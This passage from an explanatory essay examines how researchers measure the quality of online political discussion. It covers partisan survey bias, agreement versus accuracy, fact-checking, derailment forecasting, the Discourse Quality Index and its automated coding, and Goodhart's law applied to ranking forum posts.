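Studies of individual viewers suggest more separation. According to PoliSciData's summary of a 2025 study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, about one in seven Americans watch over eight hours of partisan television a month, and few of those who watch their own side's channels also watch the other side's. PsyPost's *Partisan TV consumption more widespread and isolated than previously thought* reports that partisan channels also shared very little of their audience with traditional broadcast news, which might have given viewers some common ground. Results differ by country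 and medium, however. *Ideological Asymmetries, but no Fragmentation* mapped the news that people shared on German Twitter in March 2023 and found that it was not fragmented.

People who follow no news are easy to overlook in these comparisons. Yang and González-Bailón (2025), in *More platforms, less attention to news*, tracked about 55,000 Americans across television, the web and YouTube over 39 months. People who got news on several platforms consumed more of it overall, which widened the gap between them and people who opted out. A study of overlap among news audiences could therefore find more common ground even while a growing part of the public had none.

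Audience networks don't reveal what people choose within the outlets they share, as *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) points out. Two people may visit the same newspaper's site, one for its election coverage and the other for its recipes, so even a perfect record of audiences would leave out what people take from their sources.

### Asking people what they believe

The most direct way to test whether people share facts is to ask them factual questions. The answers often differ sharply by party. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1 percent in 1980 to 5.5 percent in 1988, under a Republican president. In a 1988 survey, over 80 percent of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved since 1980, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did.

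Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether such answers reflect what people believe. In 2004 and 2008, they asked national samples of Americans about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the number of people without health insurance. They paid a random subset of respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Every question had a time limit to make answers harder to look up.

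The researchers measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favor of the respondent's party, minus the percentage that erred against it. Without payment, the figures were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 points. A small payment reduced the bias by nearly half, to 6.1 points (34.8% minus 28.7%).

In 2008, another group got no money but read a message that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. The results were similar:

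| 2008 survey | No incentive | Payment | Appeal for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that flatter own party | 38.3% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 35.7% | 33.5% |
| Errors that make own party look bad | 28.4% | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Partisan bias (points) | 9.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

An appeal costs nothing, so this result is useful to survey designers. But each of these groups had fewer than 250 people, and the reductions of about 6 points have standard errors of 3.5 or more, so the 2008 data can't show whether an appeal works as well as money.

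Bullock and colleagues published similar experiments in the same year. According to Prior and colleagues, payment in these experiments reduced the gap between the parties' answers by slightly more than half, and the gap shrank further when respondents could also earn money for answering "don't know". The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because Bullock and colleagues measured the gap differently and left out questions on which unpaid partisans didn't differ.

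### Insincere answers or biased guesses?

Researchers disagree about why payment has this effect. Some respondents may know the truth but misreport it to support their side, which is called partisan cheerleading. Others may not know the answer and guess from their politics. For example, they may assume unemployment is high because a president they dislike is in office. Payment could make the first group more honest and the second more careful. It could also lead respondents to guess which answer the researcher considers correct.

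If people are cheerleading, the two sides agree on more facts than surveys suggest. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) reports that scholars have taken this as "good news for democracy", since people who know the truth can act on it outside the survey. If people are guessing, the two sides share less knowledge, and they may rely on the same guesses when they vote.

There is evidence of both cheerleading and guessing. Schaffner and Luks showed respondents photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15 percent of Republicans chose Trump's obviously smaller crowd, compared with 4 percent of Democrats, which is hard to explain except as cheerleading. The effect of paying for "don't know" answers in the experiments by Bullock and colleagues suggests that some people were guessing and knew it.

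Later studies have found smaller effects than the first two. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* reports Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 American studies with 242 questions. The average difference between Democrats and Republicans was about 19 percent of the answer scale, and treatments designed to reduce insincere or careless answers brought it down to about 14 percent. Payment for correct answers worked best, removing about a third of the bias. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes an experiment by Peterson and colleagues in which people could read a news article before judging whether each statement was true. Payment reduced the partisan divide only slightly.

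Graham also examined views of the economy after the 2024 election, when Democrats and Republicans switched sides on how well it was doing. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that Graham attributed the gap to differences in judgement rather than exaggeration. So ordinary surveys do overstate factual disagreement, as the early experiments found, but most of the disagreement remains when people have a reason to be accurate.

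In the same data, Democrats and Republicans agree more than the debate about partisan gaps might suggest. Across Graham's 242 questions, the average Democratic and Republican answers had a correlation of 0.81 without any treatment and 0.86 with one, even though researchers expected partisan bias on most of the questions. But a correlation doesn't reflect a constant difference between the parties. If one party's average answer were 20 points higher than the other's on every question, the correlation would still be 1.

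### People can agree on a falsehood

All these figures describe how far the two sides differ, which is only part of what "shared reality" promises. Suppose that most of the town's shoppers actually arrive on foot. Let p be the share of supporters who know this and q the share of opponents who do. The chance that a randomly chosen supporter and opponent give the same answer is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

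If the two sides are the same size, the share of people who are right is (p + q)/2. The two measures can give very different results:

| Supporters who are right | Opponents who are right | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% |

Agreement and accuracy need separate scores, because a town where nearly everyone is wrong gets the same agreement score as one where nearly everyone is right.

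In the 2008 survey, the appeal for accuracy brought the parties closer to a shared reality by a measure of agreement, but respondents knew no more about the economy than before. The appeal cut partisan bias by about two thirds, while the share of correct answers hardly changed, from 33.2 to 33.5 percent. Respondents made fewer errors that flattered their party and more that made it look bad.

Agreement isn't always desirable either. Cardiff University's essay on conversational health notes that a smooth conversation with a white supremacist might require accepting many of that person's assumptions. It also argues that people from different backgrounds can expose the gaps in each other's thinking, so high scores for shared reality may mean less variety. Cortico hoped to have both, but in many disputes people disagree about which facts are relevant as well as what the facts are.

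### Who decides what is true?

Comparing people's answers is enough to measure whether they agree, but to measure accuracy, someone has to decide which answers are right. Researchers can use official statistics to check answers about the unemployment rate, but most political claims have no comparable source to check against.

One shortcut is to rate the reliability of news sources and give every article its outlet's rating. This is quick enough to apply to millions of shared links, but it hides differences between articles, as outlet labels for political slant do, and it can't rate posts without links. The public also doesn't agree on which sources are reliable. The Associated Press (2025) reported that, of Pew's 30 sources, only Forbes and the Wall Street Journal had more trust than distrust among supporters of both parties. Only 10 percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans regularly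 use Forbes, and 16 and 12 percent regularly use the Journal.

Professional fact-checkers are more precise because they judge individual claims. They can consult documents, call experts and publish their reasoning, so they can correct a belief that nearly everyone holds. But they can check only a small fraction of what people post, and they choose claims that seem important or dubious. The share of checked claims that turn out to be false is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a whole conversation.

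Crowds of ordinary readers can check far more claims than a panel of experts can, and a crowd drawn from both parties may seem fairer. In 2021, Jennifer Allen and colleagues compared crowds with experts on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while laypeople read only the headline and opening lines. The average rating from a small, politically balanced crowd correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

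This is a good result for crowds, but it partly reflects how much the experts disagreed. The experts' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.6, so the choice of fact-checker could noticeably change a conversation's accuracy score. The test also uses the experts' average as the truth, so it can't show who was right when the crowd and the experts differed.

Crowds are likely to do worst when a falsehood is familiar or welcome. In *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024), respondents rated the accuracy of negative claims about politicians and parties. They gave low ratings to a false report of an explosion near the White House and higher ratings to widely reported events, such as Senator Ted Cruz's trip to Cancún. But claims that matched common perceptions of the parties also got higher ratings, which suggests that people judge a claim partly by how familiar it sounds. One of the lowest-rated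 claims was that Trump would deport all immigrants if he won in 2024. This was a prediction, so no arbiter could have marked it true or false at the time.

Rewarding people for seeming truthful can make them less truthful. In an experiment in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), participants sent each other messages about political questions. Those who had an incentive to be perceived as truthful sent false messages about 7 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The difference was about 11 points when the truth was unwelcome to the receiver's party. A platform that promoted whatever readers rated as accurate might have the same effect, which is one reason X's Community Notes looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree.

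### Reading shared facts from posts

A survey covers only the questions its designers thought to ask, and it measures which facts people believe, not which ones they use in arguments. Measuring whether people in a conversation share the same facts would require starting from their posts. A language model could pick out the factual claims, group those that mean the same thing, and label each post as asserting, denying or questioning a claim. Researchers could then compare how often each side asserts each claim, and pass the most common claims to fact-checkers.

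Every step could go wrong. "Most shoppers drive" and "70 percent of shoppers come by car" are close enough to be grouped as the same claim, but the first could be true and the second false. Sarcasm can turn an assertion into a denial. The classifier that Hada and colleagues used had difficulty even with the simpler task of identifying whether a tweet favoured immigration.

The larger problem is that people rarely state the facts they share. Cardiff University's essay suggests measuring agreement by counting the propositions in the "common ground", which is everything all the speakers take for granted. But someone who writes "the closure will kill the bakery" takes for granted, without saying so, that the bakery depends on drivers, that it is worth saving and that the council can close the street. A count of explicit claims would miss all three. It would include the disputed claims, because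 people argue about those, so people might seem to share fewer facts than they do.

These difficulties help explain why shared reality appears to be the least developed of Cortico's four indicators. Researchers can measure the others, however imperfectly, from words, topics or audiences, without deciding who is right. A platform that scored accuracy would have to make that decision openly, and its users don't all trust the same arbiters. Researchers have tested surveys of factual belief more thoroughly than most text-based scores. Surveys can also show whether a change to a platform affects what people know, as in the experiments with re-ranked feeds, which found no effect on news knowledge. A forum could ask a random sample of its members ten factual questions before and after a debate, urging them to answer accurately, and report agreement and accuracy separately. This would show whether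 members had come to share more facts, but it wouldn't produce a score for any single post.

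## Can a whole discussion be given one score?

Toxicity and receptiveness scores apply to one text at a time. The easy way to score a discussion is to average them over all its comments, but the average doesn't depend on the order of the comments. Suppose that in the argument about the high street, Anna writes "You obviously don't care about disabled people". Ben answers that his mother uses a wheelchair and asks what gave that impression, and Anna apologizes for misreading him. If the same comments began with the apology and ended with the accusation, the average would be the same, even though Anna and Ben would end up falling out instead of clearing up a misunderstanding.

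Some researchers have therefore tried to measure the exchange itself: who answers whom, where the conversation is heading, and how it unfolds.

### Do people respond to each other?

Hughes, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Analysis of Conversation Dynamics through Participant Responsivity*, tested two ways of detecting whether one turn in a conversation responds to an earlier one. The first compares how similar the turns are in meaning, and the second uses a large language model to judge how they are related. The language model's judgments matched human annotations more closely. This is to be expected, since "No, sorry" directly answers "Did you count the buses?" but has little in common with it, while two people can both talk about parking and ignore each other. The researchers also used the model to judge whether each response was substantive, then built measures of whole conversations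 from the links between turns.

This could improve on Hada and colleagues' work, which counted any opposing reply as an encounter between claims, even if it ignored the point. But a higher rate of response doesn't always mean a better discussion. People in a furious quarrel may respond to each other constantly, refuting each other line by line. At a public meeting where residents take turns to describe how the closure would affect them, few speakers respond to the one before.

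### Predicting a personal attack

Another approach is to predict whether a conversation will derail, which usually means ending in a personal attack. After each comment, a forecasting model estimates the probability that an attack will follow, and it raises an alert when the estimate passes a threshold. Much of the data comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In this data, a conversation counts as derailed if moderators removed its last comment for being rude or hostile. Researchers pair each derailed conversation with a civil one, so guessing would be right half the time.

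*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on this task. The best, Google's Gemma2 9B, was right 71 percent of the time and raised false alarms in 34 percent of the civil conversations. Because tense conversations can recover, the paper also introduced a recovery score, which is the percentage of conversations in which a model rightly withdrew an alert minus the percentage in which it wrongly withdrew one.

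CRAFT, an older model and the least accurate, had the highest recovery score, 4.9 compared with Gemma2's 1.8. It had raised false alarms in 56 percent of the civil conversations, so it had more of them to withdraw. CRAFT withdrew about 43 percent of its false alarms, while Gemma2 withdrew about 49 percent. The recovery score is misleading unless one also considers how often a model is wrong to begin with.

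Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, gave the same task to people for the first time. Nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and tried to raise an alert before any attack appeared. In their second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6 percent of civil conversations, compared with 36.2 percent for the best model on the same set of 84 conversations. The volunteers also missed 44 percent of the attacks.

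The volunteers were slower to raise alerts than the model, and they also raised them at moments that the model rated, on average, as less tense than those that triggered its own. They seem to have waited when they expected tempers to cool. By the model's estimates, tension fell straight after 61 percent of its own alerts but only 24 percent of the volunteers'.

Kim and colleagues made the software wait in a similar way. When the estimated risk rises above the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and the system delays its warning if more than seven of them would bring the risk back down below the threshold. On the full test set, false alarms fell from 34.3 to 26.7 percent of civil conversations. The share of attacks it caught also fell, from 76.1 to 68.4 percent, so overall accuracy stayed at 70.9 percent.

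A larger share of alerts would be false on a forum where attacks are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations end in an attack. At the same error rates, the original system would raise 38 correct alerts and 326 false ones, and the patient system would raise 34 correct alerts and 254 false ones. Nearly nine in ten alerts from either system would be false. The actual share may be lower, because ordinary civil conversations may be easier to recognize than the ones researchers pick to match derailed conversations.

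A forecast of derailment may still help a moderator decide which threads to watch. But avoiding derailment is a low standard for health, because a thread in which everyone agrees or nobody replies will never derail.

### Comparing how conversations unfold

Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics*, don't focus on a single event like an attack. Their measure, ConDynS, estimates how alike two conversations are in the way they develop. A language model first summarizes the first conversation without its topic, then turns the summary into an ordered list of patterns, such as a sarcastic challenge, a defensive answer and a concession. Next, it gives each pattern a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the second conversation, with lower scores if the patterns appear there in a different order. The average of these scores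 is written c₁→c₂. The model then repeats the process in the other direction, and the final score is

ConDynS(c₁, c₂) = ½ [(c₁→c₂) + (c₂→c₁)]

If the three patterns above score 1, 0.5 and 0, their average is 0.5. If the average in the other direction is 0.7, the two conversations have a similarity of 0.6.

To test ConDynS, the researchers took 50 real conversations and had a language model write two new ones for each, one that developed similarly and one that developed differently. ConDynS picked the right match 92 percent of the time when all three conversations had the same topic, and 86 percent of the time when only the wrong match shared the original's topic. In the second case, an ordinary comparison of transcript embeddings was right just 2 percent of the time, because it almost always chose the conversation on the same topic. Li and colleagues warned about this failure of discriminant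 validity.

The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the two new conversations were based on real ones with opposite outcomes, one that ended in an attack and one that didn't. The results therefore don't show that ConDynS can detect subtler differences. The simulated conversations also contained less vulgar language than real ones.

A similarity score can't show which of two conversations is better unless someone first supplies examples of good ones. Change My View has some, because users mark the replies that changed their minds. When Jung and colleagues used ConDynS to sort 200 conversations into two groups, someone's mind had changed in 34 percent of the conversations in one group and 1 percent in the other. A platform could score new conversations by their similarity to the persuasive ones, but it would then be defining health as persuasion.

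### The Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, worked from an explicit theory of good discussion. It comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect can accept its consequences, and that people should find out which norms pass by giving and criticizing reasons. Their Discourse Quality Index, or DQI, turns this ideal into seven indicators:

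| Indicator | Lowest code | Highest code | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts them off | Speaker can take part normally | 0–1 |
| Level of justification | No reason | At least two complete reasons | 0–3 |
| Content of justification | Appeal to a group's interests | Appeal to the common good | 0–2 |
| Respect for groups that a policy would help | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark | 0–2 |
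| Respect for others' demands | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark | 0–2 |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Acknowledges and values them | 0–3 |
| Constructive politics | Holds to a position | Proposes a compromise on the matter at hand | 0–2 |

Coders score each speech separately, and they score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't happen. They skip clarifying questions, even though asking what an opponent means is one of the better signs of listening.

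The paper demonstrates the index on a House of Commons debate about women's issues in February 1998. David Rendel argued that taxing men and women separately would help abused women find the courage to leave home. His argument links the demand to a benefit, so it counts as one complete reason and scores 2 for justification. Bernard Jenkin answered a demand that women should represent women's issues by asking whether this would create "man-free zones", and the coders treated the sarcasm as disrespect for the demand.

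Some of the rules are crude. A speaker who compliments a group once and then insults it ten times still gets the top code for respect. Steenbergen and colleagues considered weighing the positive remarks against the negative ones but found that coders had trouble doing this reliably. They also left out authenticity, which Habermas considered essential, because coders can't observe whether a speaker is sincere.

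Two of the index's designers independently coded the debate's 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5 percent. But 168 of the 504 judgements were about three things that were the same in every speech. Nobody complained of an interruption or proposed a compromise, and everybody mentioned a group's interests. Without those judgements, agreement was 87 percent. Agreement on level of justification was 73 percent, with a kappa of 0.615 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This is good for such a difficult judgement, but coders who hadn't designed the index might agree less.

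Steenbergen and colleagues suggest adding up the indicators that vary between speeches and correlate with each other. In this debate, only three qualified and applied to every speech: level of justification (0–3), respect for groups (0–2) and a yes-or-no indicator for appeals to the common good (0–1). The average speech scored 3.98 out of 6. Justification can add three times as much to the total as the common good can, because its scale has more steps. Dropping the indicators that didn't vary doesn't affect comparisons between speeches in the same debate. But if someone used the same total to compare this debate with another, it would leave out that no MP had offered a compromise.

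### Letting language models do the coding

Coding by hand is slow, so Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, had six language models score 100 transcripts of committee meetings in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They split the transcripts into 700 segments of up to 1,500 words, and each model scored every segment on every category. The total is a plain average, first over the segments and then over the categories. They compared the original DQI with codebooks that a language model wrote from academic papers, Knesset transcripts or both.

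The models' scores agreed well on "respect and civility" in the codebook based on academic papers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79), but hardly better than chance on level of justification in the original DQI (0.08). One reason may be that the DQI's codes describe one person's speech, while a Knesset segment contains about 50 turns by various speakers. Almost any answer would be defensible when a model has to decide whether such a segment gives "two complete reasons".

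Codebooks based on the transcripts produced the most agreement overall, with alphas of 0.57 to 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the original DQI. But they include categories such as procedural decorum and moderator efficiency. It is easier to agree on whether a meeting was orderly than on whether its arguments were sound, so part of the improvement may come from measuring order instead of the quality of argument.

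To check validity, Shizgal and colleagues had another language model, GPT-6-luna, judge every run of three consecutive turns as good or bad deliberation. Its average judgement of each meeting had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the totals from the various codebooks, so the two automated methods rank meetings in a similar order. The model had matched human labels on 82 percent of 50 test exchanges, but the researchers had first excluded exchanges on which their human annotators disagreed. Nobody rated whole meetings, so it is unknown whether an expert who read them would agree with either method.

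People, like language models, seem to agree more about civility than about reasoning. *Norm violations in online discourse*, which draws on users' responses to moderation scenarios, reports that people were fairly consistent about whether to remove uncivil comments but disagreed widely about comments that broke epistemic norms, the standards for how people handle knowledge and evidence. For now, an automated index is likely to be most reliable at measuring the part of deliberation closest to civility.

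*In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler judgement, whether a reply engages honestly and constructively with the post it answers. The study covers replies to 601 posts on X from 2024 by major news outlets and US government agencies, each with at least 100 comments. Human coders labelled 68.3 percent of 397 randomly selected replies as bad faith. ChatGPT labelled a similar share of that sample, 69.3 percent, but 75.1 percent of all 31,283 replies. The higher overall figure therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT was much harsher than people. The sample may have been slightly unrepresentative.

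Two human coders agreed with each other 87.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.64), and ChatGPT agreed with the final human labels 89 percent of the time (kappa 0.75). Chen and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT performs as well as a human coder. The comparison slightly favours ChatGPT, because a third coder had settled the disagreements, which probably made the final labels less noisy than either coder's own.

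The bigger difficulty is that "bad faith" suggests dishonest intent, while the instructions to ChatGPT also list sarcasm, broad generalizations and simple solutions to complex problems as signs of it. Someone who sincerely believes in a simple solution could easily get the label. The 68.3 percent is better understood as the share of replies that were unconstructive, and it applies only to busy posts by prominent institutions. The paper's abstract also gives the share of bad-faith replies from verified accounts as 91.7 percent, but its results section gives 78.1 percent for the human-coded sample and 81.3 percent for the full set.

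### Two weightings, two winners

Adding indicators together makes most sense if they rise and fall together. In the Commons debate, the three indicators in the total did, with an average correlation of 0.79. Steenbergen and colleagues could compare five indicators for only nine speeches. In those speeches, respect for others' demands correlated negatively with the other four indicators, from −0.43 to −0.83. Nine speeches can't establish much, and the researchers suggest that party rivalry after the 1997 election may explain the negative correlations.

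A much larger comparison also found that reasons and respect don't always go together. Bächtiger and Lindell used DQI data to compare parliamentary debates in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States with Europolis, a 2009 event where citizens from across Europe discussed migration in small groups. The groups had balanced briefing material and trained facilitators. The politicians gave at least two complete reasons in 38.7 percent of their contributions, compared with 10.1 percent for the citizens. But the politicians were also disrespectful more often, in 23.6 percent of their contributions compared with 4.2 percent for the citizens.

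Let J be the percentage of contributions with at least two complete reasons, R the percentage that were not disrespectful, and w the weight on reasons. A simple total is then

w × J + (1 − w) × R

For the parliaments, J is 38.7 and R is 76.4. For Europolis, J is 10.1 and R is 95.8.

| Weight on reasons | Weight on respect | Parliaments | Europolis | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 57.6 | 53.0 | Parliaments |
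| 25% | 75% | 67.0 | 74.4 | Europolis |

The order changes when the weight on reasons drops below about 40 percent. (The published respect figures for parliaments add up to 107 percent, so at least one is wrong. If the mistake is in the figure for disrespect, the two weightings still give opposite results.)

The right weighting depends on what the discussion is for, so more data could not settle it. Bächtiger and Lindell suggest that public debates in parliament exist mainly to test arguments thoroughly, whereas politicians behind closed doors can listen and look for agreement. They also quote the political theorist John Dryzek's remark that the DQI is "just a comparative measure", with no agreed level at which deliberation becomes good enough.

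Cortico's indicators would pose the same problem if, as the Cardiff University essay suggests, more shared reality means less variety. Reporting each indicator separately avoids the need to choose weights, but a feed that ranks discussions still has to put one above another. A single total also gives people a target to game.

### Is a healthy discussion a calm one?

Theorists who agreed on every score in the Commons debate could still disagree about whether it was healthy. Deliberative theorists believe that citizens owe each other reasons, and that people who exchange them respectfully will make better-informed and more legitimate decisions. They would count it as a failure that no speaker offered a compromise. Bächtiger, Steenbergen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the field and wrote that discussions close to this ideal are rare, though groups sometimes do surprisingly well.

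Agonistic theorists, the best known of whom is the Belgian philosopher Chantal Mouffe, see conflict as a permanent part of politics. They think calls for consensus usually end up obscuring who lost. They want democracy to turn enemies into adversaries who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. By this standard, MPs who stand by their positions give voters a real choice, and "constructive politics" penalizes them for it.

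Other critics argue that rules of calm, reasoned speech silence people with a grievance. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that people with status find it easier to sound reasonable and be listened to, and suggested giving more room to personal testimony. Iris Marion Young similarly argued that activists who face deep inequality may have good reason to disrupt a discussion whose terms others have set. If officials ignore a person's polite letters and the person then shouts at a council meeting, only the shouting will lower the meeting's score.

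Deliberative theorists can reply that these rules also protect the weak, since the loudest people in a room without rules are rarely the most aggrieved. Respect also doesn't have to mean politeness. Steenbergen and colleagues left politeness out of the DQI partly because politicians often use courteous phrases out of convention. But sarcasm lowers the score, and humour doesn't raise it, although some critics of Habermas think humour can open up a debate.

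All three groups can object to speech that denies people equal standing, which the Leiden-led team called intolerance. They disagree much more about anger, compromise and disruption. A measure of intolerance therefore has a better claim to broad support than an index that rewards agreement or calm.

### What moderators try to preserve

In 32 interviews, Heitmayer (2026) asked Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 communities what good dialogue meant to them. Their answers generally fitted the deliberative ideals of civility and rationality but not equality. They were willing to exclude people who acted in bad faith, by which they meant repeatedly refusing to put things right after breaking the norms.

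*Assessing the quality of online dialogue* (Goddard, 2024) uses interviews with moderators to develop a norm repair model, in which repairing a broken norm is part of good dialogue. Someone who breaches a norm gets a warning or a temporary ban, and then has a chance to behave differently. The moderators worried less about the breach than about the intention behind it, and they used warnings partly to find out what it was.

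What a person does after a warning is a better test of bad faith than a single reply, which is what Chen and colleagues used. If two people post the same sarcastic remark and only one apologizes after a warning, a classifier given only the remark has to label both the same way. A forum could instead measure repair by recording how often people who are warned come back and take part without breaking the rules again.

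A repair rate would depend on how fair the warnings were. People who think a rule is unjust may refuse to "repair" anything, as Young's activists probably would. The interviews also give only the moderators' side, and moderators have reason to see the people they banned as acting in bad faith. A forum could raise its rate by banning everyone who argued with a warning and leaving them out of the count.

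### The European Union's "civic discourse" duty

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, whether their services have negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. The Act doesn't define civic discourse or specify how to measure it.

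In the first reports, which became public in late 2024, companies generally rated risks by likelihood and severity and described their policies and safeguards. Civil society groups that reviewed the reports in 2025 complained that the reports contained too little data to show whether the safeguards worked. The ratings record a company's judgement of a danger and don't measure whether people on the platform give reasons, answer each other or settle their quarrels. For example, a company that removed more posts with false voting dates could fairly report a lower risk to elections, even if political arguments on its service were as bad as before.

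The Act also lets approved researchers request platform data to study these risks. If they got random samples of whole threads from several platforms, they could have people code them all by the same rules and publish each indicator separately. Regulators could then compare platforms without first deciding how to weight respect against good reasons.

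## What happens to a measure once it becomes a target?

A forum that scores a sample of its posts each month may decide to also rank posts by that score. Goodhart's law predicts that the score will then become a worse guide to the discussion. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* quotes Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

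The short version of Goodhart's law is too sweeping, since some targets remain fairly good measures for years. How badly a measure deteriorates and what anyone can do about it depend on the cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes.

### Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial

Suppose the forum ranks posts by a receptiveness score. Some posts score highly because their writers really are open to other views, and some because the software overrates them. The posts at the very top tend to benefit from both, so they are usually good, but not as good as their scores suggest. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for noise. The effect requires no cheating and occurs with every imperfect measure. *Embedded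 Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because a statistician can estimate how much to discount a high score. But if every score shrinks by the same proportion, the posts stay in the same order and the feed doesn't change.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between score and quality holds for ordinary posts but fails for extreme ones. The receptiveness algorithm learned from texts with about one expression of agreement per 100 words. If its coefficients apply to counts, a short post that repeated "I agree" ten times would score 2.6 standard deviations higher, though few readers would find it receptive.

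Causal Goodhart happens when the people in charge change the score without changing what it is meant to measure. The forum could add a button that inserts "I understand your point" into every draft. People who understand their opponents may well write this, but inserting the phrase doesn't create understanding. Scores would rise without anyone listening better, and the phrase would no longer help identify people who do listen.

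Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Someone who wants to deny newcomers the vote can learn which phrases score well and use them in the proposal. Manheim and Garrabrant also include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. If a forum gave points for apologizing, some members might start quarrels so they could apologize.

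*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be a useful category, and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection is reasonable, since a top-scoring post can be worse than its score suggests even when the relationship between score and quality hasn't broken down. The categories are still useful to a platform because they need different remedies. A more accurate score reduces regressional error but won't necessarily stop people from gaming it.

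### A worked example

Suppose scores and true quality are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that their correlation is 0.48, the same as the correlation between the language-model scorer's receptiveness scores and human ratings.

The top 1 percent of posts are those that score above 2.326. The average score above a cut-off c is

φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of posts above it. Here that is 0.02665/0.01, or 2.67. The average quality of the same posts is 0.48 × 2.67 = 1.28. They are well above average, but a feed that could select on quality directly would reach 2.67.

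Now let 5 percent of writers add stock phrases that raise their scores by 3 and do nothing for quality. The cut-off for the top 1 percent rises to about 3.85. Only about 6 in 100,000 ordinary posts score that high. A post with added phrases needs just 0.85 on its own merits, which about 20 percent of posts have. The sums add up to the required 1 percent:

(0.05 × 0.199) + (0.95 × 0.00006) ≈ 0.0100

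Posts with added phrases therefore make up more than 99 percent of the top 1 percent. Without the phrases, these posts would have scored 1.40 on average, so their average quality is 0.48 × 1.40 = 0.67. The few ordinary posts in the top 1 percent are better, and they raise the group's overall average to 0.68.

The result changes with the number of people who add phrases and with how much the phrases are worth:

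| Who adds phrases | Their share of the top 1% | Average score of the top 1% | Average quality of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 2.67 | 1.28 |
| 5% of writers, gaining 1.44 | 59% | 3.04 | 1.05 |
| 5% of writers, gaining 3 | 99% | 4.40 | 0.68 |
| Everybody, gaining 3 | 100% | 5.67 | 1.28 |

The second row uses the gain writers actually made after the short lesson in receptiveness, measured in standard deviations of the older algorithm's scores. A gain of 3 may therefore be high, though writers using software might manage it. In both rows with 5 percent, the forum's managers would see scores at the top of the feed rise while the posts got worse. If everybody adds the same phrases, the ranking recovers completely because nobody gains an advantage, but a monthly chart of average scores would show an enormous improvement even though the posts had not improved.

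The example assumes that people who add phrases write posts that are, on average, as good as everyone else's. The top of the feed will be worse than the table shows if these people are mostly propagandists, and better if they mostly care about getting along.

The distribution of errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are (the tail of the distribution). When they are common enough, choosing more strictly by score can make the selection worse.

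The phrase-adders have a similar effect over part of the range. If they gain 3, average quality is 0.56 in the top 20 percent of posts but only 0.43 in the top 5 percent, because phrase-adders make up about a quarter of the larger group and three quarters of the smaller one. Average quality rises to 0.68 in the top 1 percent, where the phrase-adders compete almost entirely with each other.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

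In January 2018, weeks before Twitter asked for help measuring healthy conversation, Facebook announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that it would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the News Feed. Posts from friends and family would take precedence over those from publishers and businesses. Facebook anticipated some gaming, and would keep demoting "engagement bait", which goads people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable.

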